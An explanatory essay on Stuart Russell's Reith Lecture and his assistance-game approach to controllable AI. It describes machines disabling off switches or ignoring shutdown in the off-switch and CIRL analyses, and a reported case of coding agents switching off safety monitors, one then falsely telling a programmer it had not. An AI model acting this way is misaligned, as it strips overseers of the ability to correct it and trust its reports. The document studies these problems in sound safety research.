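# Stuart Russell's Reith Lecture "AI: A Future for Humans" and its vision of beneficial AI

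## The lecture and its three principles

"AI: A Future for Humans" is the last of the four 2021 BBC Reith Lectures by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argued that people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves if engineers build them to serve human preferences and to start out not knowing what those preferences are. The Reith Lectures are an annual radio series, begun in 1948 in honour of the BBC's first director-general, Lord Reith. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the textbook most AI students learn from. He was the first computer scientist to give the lectures, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he founded.

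The series, *Living with Artificial Intelligence*, began with "The Biggest Event in Human History", "AI in Warfare" and "AI in the Economy". Russell gave the fourth lecture at the National Innovation Centre for Data in Newcastle upon Tyne, for broadcast on 22 December 2021, as UKRI announced in *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021). Prolific North's *BBC Reith Lectures on living alongside AI* (2021) reported the BBC's original title as "AI – A Future For Humans?", but the BBC had dropped the question mark by the time of the broadcast.

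The outline of the lecture comes from BBC Radio 4's description of *AI: A Future for Humans*; Prospect's review of the series, *How dangerous is AI?* (2021); and a brief summary of all four talks, *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*. The best sources for the reasoning behind it are Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), his essay *If We Succeed* (2022), and an interview he gave to the World Economic Forum just after the lectures.

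Russell starts from a short argument, which he set out in *If We Succeed*. Intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, and they are going to build machines more intelligent than themselves. So they will need a way of "retaining power, forever" over machines much more powerful than they are. Alan Turing had reached much the same point in 1951, when he told an audience in Manchester to expect machines to take control at some stage.

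The entities Russell means are general-purpose AI systems, which can quickly learn to do any intellectual task people can do, at least as well as they do. He uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. A machine could take power from people in this sense without being hostile to them or conscious. It would only need an objective that differs from theirs and enough competence to achieve it.

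### The standard model

In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model", in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it finds the best way to achieve it. A satnav is given a quantity to minimise, such as travel time, and searches for the route that keeps it lowest. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error which behaviour brings the most numerical reward over time. Control engineers, statisticians and economists work in the same way, with their own names for the quantity they minimise or maximise. Russell does not dispute how much the approach has achieved, but he calls it a mistake.

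In a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell explains that the mistake was to apply a definition of human intelligence to machines. We call people intelligent when their actions are likely to achieve their objectives. That is reasonable for people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but machines have no such entitlement. If a machine's objective differs from what people want, more intelligence makes matters worse, because the machine gets better at achieving the wrong thing. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already warned in 1960, after seeing a program learn to play draughts better than its creator, that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

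In the Reith series, Russell gave the example of a machine told to correct the acidification of the oceans. (Robin Pomeroy, who raised the example with him in the World Economic Forum interview, said it came from "one of" the lectures but didn't say which.) The machine performs well by the standard model's measure, because it finds a catalytic reaction that corrects the acidity very efficiently. But the reaction also consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone dies over several hours.

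Adding a condition to the objective protects one thing and leaves everything else exposed. Russell said in the interview that if the objective were rewritten to protect the oxygen, the reaction might poison the fish, so somebody would add the fish, then the seaweed, and so on. The machine will use up any amount of a quantity missing from its objective for the slightest gain in the quantities that are included. The list of conditions would therefore have to cover everything that anybody cares about, and its writers would have to think of every item before a machine more inventive than they are found a use for it.

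People can patch a weak machine's objective after it fails, but Russell does not expect that to work with a strong machine. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would act in advance to make sure it achieves that objective. It would acquire resources and defend itself against interference, which would include attempts to patch the objective.

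Russell sees a small-scale case of this in social media, where the objective is to get people to click. In *Human Compatible* he argues that the algorithms learned to change their users, because people with more extreme views are easier to predict, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He was more careful in the World Economic Forum interview, where he said that the companies hold the data and that what outsiders have been able to analyse is suggestive but not conclusive. The mechanism is plausible, and his own mathematical models produce it, but he left open how much of the world's polarisation it explains.

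### The three principles

Russell's remedy is to leave the objective where it is, in people, and to have machines pursue it there. He puts this as three principles:

1. A machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

He had set these out two years earlier in *Human Compatible*, and Prospect's report of the lectures gives them in nearly the same words. *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article, traces the underlying idea to a winter evening in 2014, when Russell was riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal and listening to the piece he was about to practise, Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It struck him that AI ought to support moments like that.

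In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a podcast interview about the book, Russell granted that the first principle can look too obvious to need stating, comparing it to "motherhood and apple pie". But he argued that the standard model requires a machine only to optimise its objective, so whether anyone benefits depends on what that objective is.

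"Preferences" is a term from economics, and Russell uses it in a very wide sense. In the World Economic Forum interview he defined a person's preferences as a ranking of all possible futures, covering everything that matters to that person, not just pizza toppings or votes. *If We Succeed* is more exact and refers to preferences "among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is any gamble that leads to different futures with different probabilities.

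The lotteries matter because a machine can seldom predict with certainty what its actions will bring about. Suppose a person ranks future A above B and B above C, and the machine must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. The ranking alone does not settle the choice, so the machine also needs information about how the person feels about gambles. Suppose she is indifferent between B and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of A and a 20 per cent chance of C. If A scores 1 and C scores 0, B must score 0.8. The even gamble averages 0.5, so the machine should choose B. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions ranks gambles by an average of this kind, which economists call expected utility.

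Nobody could write such a ranking down, and parts of it are unknown even to the person whose ranking it is. Russell's example in the interview was durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. He did not know which group he belonged to, so he could not say whether he would like a future in which he ate durian every day. Even someone with unlimited patience could not specify her objectives completely, as the standard model requires, because she cannot yet report some of her own preferences.

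Durian is an easy case, though, because one bite would show whether a person likes it and would barely change them. Other experiences, such as a university education, change what people want. Russell said in the same interview that moral philosophy has no good answer to whether a machine should act for the person as they are now or as they will become.

The second principle departs from the standard model. In the lectures, as quoted by Prospect, Russell said, "We have to build AI systems that know they don't know the true objective". A system can lack knowledge of its objective without representing that uncertainty. Russell told 80,000 Hours that a typical reinforcement learning system has no internal description of its objective; training has shaped it to collect reward, and it has no way to register that the reward might be wrong. He wants the machine to represent its uncertainty as a probability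 distribution over what people might prefer, so that the uncertainty can affect what the machine does. He finds it odd that his field took so long to consider this. By the 1980s, AI researchers had accepted that a machine cannot be certain about the state of the world or the effects of its actions, but they still assumed that it knew its objective perfectly.

A technical point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* shows why the third principle is needed in addition to uncertainty. If a machine gives a probability of 60 per cent to one account of what a person wants and 40 per cent to another, and can never learn more, the best it can do is maximise the weighted average of the two. That average is itself a fixed objective, so the machine is back in the standard model. If evidence can arrive while the machine is running, however, it has something to gain by waiting or asking.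 Russell and his colleagues work this out in mathematical models called assistance games, from which they derive a machine's willingness to let people switch it off. The standard model would also return as a special case if people ever managed to specify an objective completely and correctly, because the machine would have nothing left to learn.

The evidence for people's preferences is their behaviour, which Russell again defines broadly. *If We Succeed* includes inaction, commands, requests and permissions, along with the artefacts people make and the social structures they live in. The summary *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures* adds written records, and justifies the breadth on the grounds that some people may be mistaken in what they say or may be bad actors. Russell suggested to 80,000 Hours that a machine could form a general picture of human preferences from books, including novels,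 and then refine it for a particular person.

The machine has to infer the purpose behind each act from this evidence, and a wrong inference gives it a wrong objective. In that interview, Russell gave the example of someone at a cash machine. The person is probably withdrawing money, but if he steps back and does the whole thing again, he may be trying to get round the withdrawal limit, and if a camera is pointing at him, he is probably an actor.

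### The contrast with Asimov

The number three alludes to the Three Laws that govern robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. A robot must not harm a human being or stand by while one comes to harm; it must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the other two. Russell wrote his principles "partly in deference" to these laws, according to text from the series reproduced in a HIFA forum post, *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*. *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures* reports that in the fourth lecture he recalled that the EU had asked him whether Asimov's laws could become actual law, and that he had called them illogical and unworkable.

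Asimov's laws are for robots, which consult them constantly as they decide what to do. Russell told the World Economic Forum that his principles are for researchers, to guide them in setting up the mathematical problem that a machine's algorithm will then solve. A robot built this way would not store the text of the three principles.

Russell's principles also treat risk differently from Asimov's laws. Asimov's first law requires a guarantee of no harm, which a self-driving car cannot give because another driver could always swerve into it. Russell said that a car that obeyed the first law would never leave the garage. His principles rely instead on human preferences, including preferences between uncertain outcomes. People accept a small risk of a crash to get to work, and a machine that serves their preferences would weigh the risk as they do.

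Russell considers the third law unnecessary. If a robot is helping people get what they prefer, the first principle already gives it a reason to stay in working order. If its continued existence is useless or harmful to them, it should get rid of itself, like the robot in the film *Interstellar* that goes cheerfully into a black hole so the human crew can escape.

Russell counts commands as behaviour, so a machine built on his principles would treat an order as evidence of what a person wants, and usually as strong evidence. Other evidence could outweigh it, so the machine could in principle conclude that an order does not reflect what its owner prefers, which Asimov's second law would never permit.

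### Menus, market research and democracy

BBC Radio 4 also reports Russell's claim in the lecture that "echoes of the new model" already exist in menus, market research and democracy. Its description does not explain these examples, and the interpretation that follows is not Russell's.

Someone acting for other people without knowing their preferences can use their behaviour to find out. Restaurant cooks don't know what each diner wants, so the restaurant prints a menu and they wait for the order before cooking. A company commissions market research to reduce its uncertainty about its customers before it commits to a product.

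Market research fits the second and third principles but not the first, because the company wants to learn what customers prefer so that it can make money from them. If it could raise its profits by changing their preferences, it might well do that instead, as Russell believes the social media algorithms do. A menu falls short in a different way, because diners can choose only among the dishes the kitchen thought to offer.

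Democracy comes closest to Russell's three principles. A democratic government is supposed to serve its citizens' preferences, cannot know them all, and learns about them from votes, petitions and protests. Elections also let voters dismiss a government that has misread them without having to show exactly where it went wrong, much as Russell wants people to be able to switch off a machine.

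## Why an uncertain machine would ask first and accept being switched off

A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to keep people from switching it off because, as Russell put it in *Human Compatible*, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He uses assistance games to argue that a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

### How an assistance game works

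The simplest assistance game has two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on what they do and on the person's preferences. Only the person knows these preferences. As Russell describes it in *If We Succeed*, the robot starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the preferences the person might have. It then watches what the person does and, after each action, uses the ordinary rules of probability to make some preferences more probable and others less so.

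Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old letters. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that its owner wants the box gone and a 40 per cent chance that she treasures it. When it picks up the box, she reaches for the off switch. If she would do that nine times in ten when she treasures the letters, and one time in ten by mistake when she wants them gone, the probability that she wants them gone falls from 60 per cent to about 14 per cent.

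Russell and his colleagues first called the assistance game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers what people want from what they do, but it assumes they act as they would with no robot in the room. In an assistance game, the owner knows that the robot is learning from her and that she will share in the results, so she has a reason to teach it. She might spend ten minutes sorting a few letters into "keep" and "throw" piles. This is a slow way to tidy a room, but the robot can interpret the piles as a lesson and then sort the rest correctly.

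### The off-switch result

Say throwing out the box is worth +10 to the owner if she wants it gone and −10 if she treasures it. The average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so a robot that could learn nothing more would throw the box out.

Whether the robot gains by waiting depends on what might stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) contrast a person with a bolt of lightning. If lightning switches the robot off half the time, whatever the owner wants, waiting reduces the expected value from 2 to 1, so the robot does better to act at once. But the owner decides whether to press the switch based on what she wants, so her decision gives the robot information it lacks.

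Their game gives the robot three options. It can act without asking, for instance by disabling the switch first. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce its plan and wait, so that the owner either allows it or switches the robot off. Let U be the value of the action to her, and E the average over the robot's beliefs:

| The robot's choice | Expected value | Box of letters |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | E[U] | 2 |
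| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | E[max(U, 0)] | 6 |

A rational owner allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting always gives the larger of U and 0. That result is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be less than 0 or the average of U. In the example, waiting keeps all of the possible gain (0.6 × 10) and removes all of the possible loss.

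Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure gains a little by waiting. If it is completely certain, waiting is worth the same as the better of its other two options, so it has no reason to keep the switch working.

### When the person makes mistakes

The derivation assumes that the owner always judges correctly. Suppose instead that she judges wrongly with probability e, whether or not the letters matter to her. The robot then gets the gain only when she correctly allows the action, and suffers the loss only when she wrongly allows it. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4.

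If the robot learns more and becomes 95 per cent sure that she wants the box gone, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it waits only if e is below 0.05. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

Asking is also worthwhile only if it bothers the owner little. Suppose each interruption takes away 1 from the value the owner gets. The robot that is 60 per cent sure should still ask a perfect judge, because asking has an expected value of 5 and acting without asking has an expected value of 2. If the robot is 95 per cent sure, it should act without asking, because the expected values are then 8.5 for asking and 9 for acting.

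Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic pattern of error, in which people often slip when little is at stake and seldom when a lot is. They took the robot's belief about U to be a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and found that the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (how steeply the chance of permission rises with U) − |μ| × (the chance that the person overrules the robot).

The robot defers more when it is less certain and when the person's decisions better serve her interests. Their example of justified disobedience is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Because the car knows what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, giving the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) later solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and showed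 that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. With more uncertainty than that, it defers more readily but proposes worse actions, and the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

### What happens as the machine learns

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, has objected that a learning machine will eventually stop deferring to people. Its article on the *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an option that the off-switch game leaves out. The robot can disable the switch, keep studying people until it has nothing useful left to learn, and then act on what it has learned.

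Suppose the owner of the letters misjudges one time in ten. Waiting for her decision is then worth 5. If the robot can find out for certain what she wants by reading her diary, disabling the switch, reading the diary and acting on it is worth 6. A robot that can foresee this has a reason to disable the switch now, while it is still unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this gap. In their game, the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from her decision about the switch.

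Convincing the robot that it can learn nothing more from people would not help either. It would then treat a person reaching for the switch as uninformative, and would maximise the average of its remaining guesses about what people want.

In the diary case the owner is better off, apart from her privacy, because the robot learned the truth. The danger is that a robot could learn something false instead. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an imaginary AI that has wrongly concluded that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It asks people for their favourite colour and then has no further use for them.

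Russell replied in the same post that continuing to observe people is itself an action. If observing might do harm, for example by blocking a train track, an uncertain machine would ask about that too. If it is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem with it. He also said the paperclip machine is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to everything else people might want. He added that if the prior missed the truth by only 0.1 per cent, so that people got 99.9 per cent of the available value, they would probably still do far better than they could by themselves.

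Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking once it expects that more evidence will not be worth the effort of collecting, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to converge on something far from what they value. He added that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that would not let anyone switch it off, though it would be safe to leave running.

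Yudkowsky agreed with Russell that a rule for learning preferences would probably be much simpler than a full description of what people want. Russell compared writing such a rule to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. They disagreed about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent doesn't settle this, because it relies on a small error in the model causing only a small loss. In his own example of the acidified oceans, everyone died because the objective omitted a single item.

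*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) had already shown how a faulty model can make an off switch fail. (CIRL is the older name for assistance games.) In Carey's game, the person recommends one of two actions, and the machine decides whether to follow the recommendation. One action always yields 1. The other yields 2 half the time and −50 the other half, and only the person knows which it will be. Nine machines in ten have correct software. In the tenth, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the machine counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

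The faulty machine takes the risky option whatever the person advises, and it ignores an order to shut down, because nothing the person could reveal would change its decision. This leads to disaster in 5 per cent of games, which amounts to an average loss of 2.5 across all games. Since no game can yield more than 2, the person would be better off without the machine.

Engineers can improve the result by building the machine to obey a shutdown order regardless of its calculations. The person then orders the safe option and shuts down any machine that does something else. Correct machines yield 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But the average turns negative again if a faulty machine can find a route that avoids the point where the person could stop it. Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown also creates a problem, because a large enough reward makes even a correct machine shut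 down when it could be useful.

Russell's reply to Yudkowsky applies here too. A machine with the wrong sign is certain of something false, and a broad enough prior would have allowed for the mistake. Carey answers that no computer can reason about every possible world and every possible set of preferences, so engineers will have to use approximations, and people want an off switch in case those approximations fail. Carey's argument is stronger, because uncertainty produces deference when the machine's model is roughly right, but people need the switch most when the model is wrong. He suggests looking for designs in which shutdown depends on one small piece of code that engineers can verify.

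### When the machine knows things the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped that assumption. Russell co-wrote the paper, so he helped identify this limit on the result.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine doesn't. The machine has some code for the job and knows which version the code was written for, which she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

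| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair can raise that to 7/4 if the machine waits only when it has the new code, which could crash the computer. It runs the old code without asking, since the worst result is a harmless failure. So the best policy includes acting without permission, even though the person is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the machine.

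Garber and colleagues proved that the machine can always defer to the person if she has all of its information, and never needs to defer if it has all of hers. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can, counterintuitively, make the machine defer less often. Letting the two communicate can have the same effect. In one construction, adding one message to those the machine can send takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. Deferring is partly a signal (in the file example, she learns from it which code the machine has), and changing the information either side has can change the best use of that signal.

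Garber and colleagues argue that these policies are a concern even though they give the person the highest payoff, because the payoff in a model may leave out some of what she cares about. A machine that avoids shutdown to maximise that payoff could then do harm. The researchers left open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

One way to restore deference is to make it a separate goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of separate utilities can guarantee deference in an adapted version of Garber's game. In that model, an off switch counts as working only if a machine that waits and is then told to stop ends up off. This departs from Russell's original idea, in which deference follows from the machine's uncertainty without a separate goal.

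### What "provably beneficial" covers

Russell calls AI "provably beneficial" when a theorem shows, under stated assumptions, that people are no worse off for having it. *If We Succeed* lists three results about machines that solve assistance games, including the off-switch result. Another is that the machine has "nonnegative value to humans", provided its prior meets certain conditions on bias and support (the set of preferences the machine treats as possible).

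An uncertain machine would also be what Russell calls "minimally invasive". It would generally avoid changing a feature of the world if it did not know how people valued it. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to hurt them than to help. Faced with the acidified oceans, a machine unsure how much people cared about oxygen would look for a reaction that left the atmosphere alone, or ask first. Russell adds that even a machine with no knowledge of human preferences would take "empowering" actions, which give people more options. Clearing a blocked doorway is a simple example.

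These guarantees hold on average, as calculated from the machine's beliefs. If the owner of the letters errs one time in ten, the robot that is 60 per cent sure and waits for her decision will still destroy letters she treasures in 4 per cent of cases. This is consistent with the theorem, because she is better off on average with the robot than without it.

The proofs are also about mathematical games. To apply them to a real machine, engineers would need to show that its prior includes the truth, that its model of human error is accurate, and that its software calculates without a mistake like the one in Carey's example. The off-switch theorem covers a single decision, with one person whose preferences are settled and who can answer without any burden. "Provably" therefore fairly describes the mathematics, but nobody has yet proved anything comparable about a general-purpose AI system.

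### Playing the game at scale

For years researchers could solve only toy assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In a version of the video game Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house from blocks on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person can see the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

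A standard trial-and-error learning algorithm failed at this. Most of its early attempts put blocks in the wrong place and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses those predictions to compare possible moves, looking ahead as a chess program does.

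The assistant also needed a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and combined a program that imitated them with one that planned ahead. Working alone, this simulated person took 245 building actions per session. With AssistanceZero, it took 179 and completed slightly more of the house. The assistant built about a quarter of the house. Another assistant, trained to imitate a human expert by a method that resembles an early stage of chatbot training, built about 3 per cent and saved the simulated person only about four actions.

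Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it inferred the mistake and removed the others.

The experiment shows that a machine can help a person while uncertain which of a very large number of possible goals the person has, which many researchers had thought impractical. It is weaker evidence about control, because the assistant had no off switch to protect and every possible goal was a house the designers could describe exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant only for its own moves, and warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

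They plan to apply the method to language models. One model would play a user with a task in mind, the assistant would have to discover the task through conversation, and another model that knew the task would judge the result. An assistant trained this way would gain by asking questions, and would gain less by fooling the user, because the user would not score it.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a theoretical study, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), again including Russell, analysed a game that repeats over many rounds. The person's preferences may differ from round to round, and the assistant sees only her actions. They produced the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee that the pair's average payoff will, over time, approach at least 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that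 no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed learning method as well, which real people would not do. Even though the two players want exactly the same thing, they have to work out a shared code that lets the assistant infer what she wants from her actions, and the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the size of the game.

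### Today's language models

Companies do not train today's leading language models by solving assistance games, and the models don't reliably ask before they interfere with human oversight. In October 2026, OpenAI described two agents that had weakened its safety monitoring during routine coding work. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one switched off security alerts after being told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and the other removed its monitor and then told a programmer that it had not. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and could not tell whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. Russell's proposed machine would have treated the instruction about messages as weak evidence that anyone wanted the alerts off, and would have asked before switching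 them off. The cases show that the ability to follow instructions does not automatically bring the deference he wants, though they do not test his theory, because the agents were not built on it.

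## The future if control succeeds: abundance and human enfeeblement

BBC Radio 4 announced that Russell would end the lecture with the consequences of success in AI "for our future as a species". In his essay and interviews, he says that if engineers solve the problem of control and general-purpose AI serves people as he intends, people could become much richer, but they could also lose the ability to run their own civilisation.

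### A respectable living standard for everyone

According to *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures*, Russell said in the first lecture that general-purpose AI could raise everyone on Earth to a "respectable" standard of living. In *If We Succeed*, he takes "respectable" to mean the 88th percentile in the United States. To reach that standard, world output would have to rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. For 7.8 billion people, that is an increase from a little under $10,000 per person to about $96,000.

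He then calculates what the extra income, $674 trillion a year, would be worth as a single sum today. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 61 cents now, and an income that continues for ever is worth its yearly amount divided by 0.05. The extra income is therefore worth $13.5 quadrillion, which *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, a BBC article about the series, rounds up to $14 quadrillion. This assumes the whole increase arrives at once. If it takes ten years, the value falls to $9.4 quadrillion, and if it takes twenty, to $6.8 quadrillion.

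The last tenfold rise in output per head took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, and needed inventions such as railways, electricity and computers. Russell's estimate requires no further inventions of that kind. He expects machines to use existing technology more cheaply and on a larger scale, without the layers of specialists and contractors that big projects now need. In principle, anyone could call on a team of software agents and robots to design a bridge, cook dinner for a hundred guests or teach a child to read.

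Russell uses the figure mainly to explain why so much money is going into AI, and it is more useful for that than as a forecast. He concedes that land and human attention would become relatively more expensive, and a prosperous American's standard of living depends partly on both. A tenfold rise in output also does not guarantee that everyone gets a share, since companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology. According to the same summary of the series, he said in the third lecture that he knew of no near-term answer to inequality "other than redistribution".

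### Keynes and the art of life

The economist John Maynard Keynes imagined a similar future in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He expected that within a century people would need to work only about fifteen hours a week, and would then face the permanent problem of how to live "wisely and agreeably and well". He dreaded the change because he thought evolution and upbringing had fitted people to strive. Podbean's description of the third lecture includes the same worry about whether people were born to "strive" and what they will do if machines take over most of the work.

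Part of Russell's answer is that people will work for one another. In the World Economic Forum interview, he argued that humans have an advantage in this work because they know from experience how it feels to hit a thumb with a hammer, lose a parent or be jilted. *Nine Things You Should Know About AI* quotes him as saying in the series that "we can still supply our humanity". The jobs he had in mind include therapist, tutor, companion and carer, and he wanted this work to help people grow instead of making them dependent.

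Much of this work is badly paid today. Russell said in the interview that parents pay a babysitter about $5 an hour and an orthopaedic surgeon $5,000, although they care more about their children than about a broken leg. He thinks this is because the surgeon knows how to fix the leg, while nobody really knows how to make a child's life go well. He told 80,000 Hours that the surgeon relies on about a trillion dollars of research, and that the caring professions need decades of comparable research and educational reform.

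### What enfeeblement is

Enfeeblement is the loss of human skill, understanding and independence that follows when machines run things for people. It is different from unemployment. A doctor who approves a machine's diagnoses all day has a job but may no longer be able to make a diagnosis herself. An engineer who loses her job to a machine still understands what makes a bridge stand up.

Enfeeblement can also happen without machines seizing control. The machines can have exactly the objectives people want them to have, and people hand over the work willingly. People can still switch the machines off, but they may no longer know when to do so.

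Enfeeblement would weaken the case for machines deferring to people, which in the off-switch game depends on how well the person judges. As people understand less, they make more mistakes, and a machine built on Russell's principles has less reason to defer to them. Adults could end up like the toddler in the self-driving car, whom the car has little reason to obey.

### A trillion years of teaching

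Russell's argument, put together from the two interviews, runs as follows:

1. A civilisation lasts only if each generation learns how to run it.
2. This has taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning, in an unbroken chain of tens of thousands of generations.
3. Books can store what people know, but they cannot run a civilisation, so people have always had to learn.
4. General-purpose AI could run it for them.
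5. People make the effort to learn mainly because they have to.
6. Once machines run everything, that reason disappears and the chain may break.

A trillion person-years of learning is a plausible estimate, since it comes to about ten years for each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived.

The fifth premise is the easiest to dispute. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Russell for 80,000 Hours, objected that people learn many things out of curiosity and that AI could make learning more entertaining than ever. Russell answered that curiosity depends on culture, since children who grow up alone in the wild do not write poetry or try to learn physics. He argued that schools give grades and academies give Nobel prizes because society needs competent people, and that these customs might decay very rapidly when it stops needing them.

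The example of the wild children shows that curiosity needs a culture. Russell also has to show that a culture of learning cannot survive once learning has no practical use. Chess is one counterexample, since millions of people still study it although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But people choose chess because they enjoy it. A civilisation also depends on sewage treatment and power grid maintenance, which curiosity alone might not lead enough people to study.

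If people stopped passing knowledge from one generation to the next, the machines would still hold it and could teach it to anyone who asked. The knowledge would therefore be easier to recover than if a library had been lost, as long as the machines kept working and somebody wanted to learn.

### *The Machine Stops* and *WALL-E*

Russell often illustrates the danger with E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909). Forster's characters live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies everything they need. Russell told the World Economic Forum that they have email backlogs, video calls and something very like an iPad. They can think of nothing more useful to do than listen to one another's lectures. When the Machine begins to fail, nobody understands it well enough to repair it, and its inhabitants die when it stops.

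In the same interview, he called the film *WALL-E* (2008) a modern version of the story. In the film, humans have left a ruined Earth for a spaceship, where robots do all the work and people lie in floating chairs, too fat and weak to walk. The ship does not break down and the machines still look after them, but they have lost their abilities, which would be bad even if the machines lasted for ever.

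Forster's story is about the danger of fragile machinery, which engineers could reduce with backup systems and machines that repair other machines. Better engineering would not help the passengers in *WALL-E*, because it would only make them more comfortable. The film is more hopeful than the story, since its captain becomes curious about Earth, struggles to his feet and switches off the autopilot. But a society that has lost its teachers and its habit of learning would be unlikely to recover within days, as the people in the film do.

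*WALL-E* also came up in the lecture series in connection with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. *Nine Things You Should Know About AI* reports that some economists oppose it as an admission of failure that would bring people closer to the life in the film. Russell's own worry doesn't depend on how people get their money, since a rich person with no practical reason to learn anything would be in the same position.

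### Would a good machine refuse to help?

Russell believes his first principle already covers enfeeblement. He told 80,000 Hours that in the long run people do not want to depend on machines so much that they lose their own abilities. A machine that serves their preferences would therefore sometimes refuse to help. His example was a machine that tells someone to tie their own shoelaces, as parents do once a child is old enough to learn.

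The third principle makes this harder, because the machine learns what people prefer from what they do, and people who say they want to stay fit still take the lift. The machine would have to decide whether taking the lift reflects a real preference or momentary laziness. Russell allows for this in principle, since he wants machines to model how human behaviour departs from human preferences. But a machine that attributes choices to weakness too readily could discount almost anything people choose.

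Preferences can also change along with abilities. Someone who has never learned to cook may not miss it, and a generation that grows up with machines may sincerely prefer to be looked after. Russell leaves open whether a machine should serve the present or the future person. If machines serve the preferences each generation already has, they could satisfy everyone while human ability declines.

A machine that serves one person at a time could miss the problem. Each person might want humanity to keep its skills and still want a machine to do her own accounts. Learning bookkeeping herself would make almost no difference to humanity, so an assistant that acts only on her preferences would do the accounts for her. If every assistant does the same, nobody learns bookkeeping.

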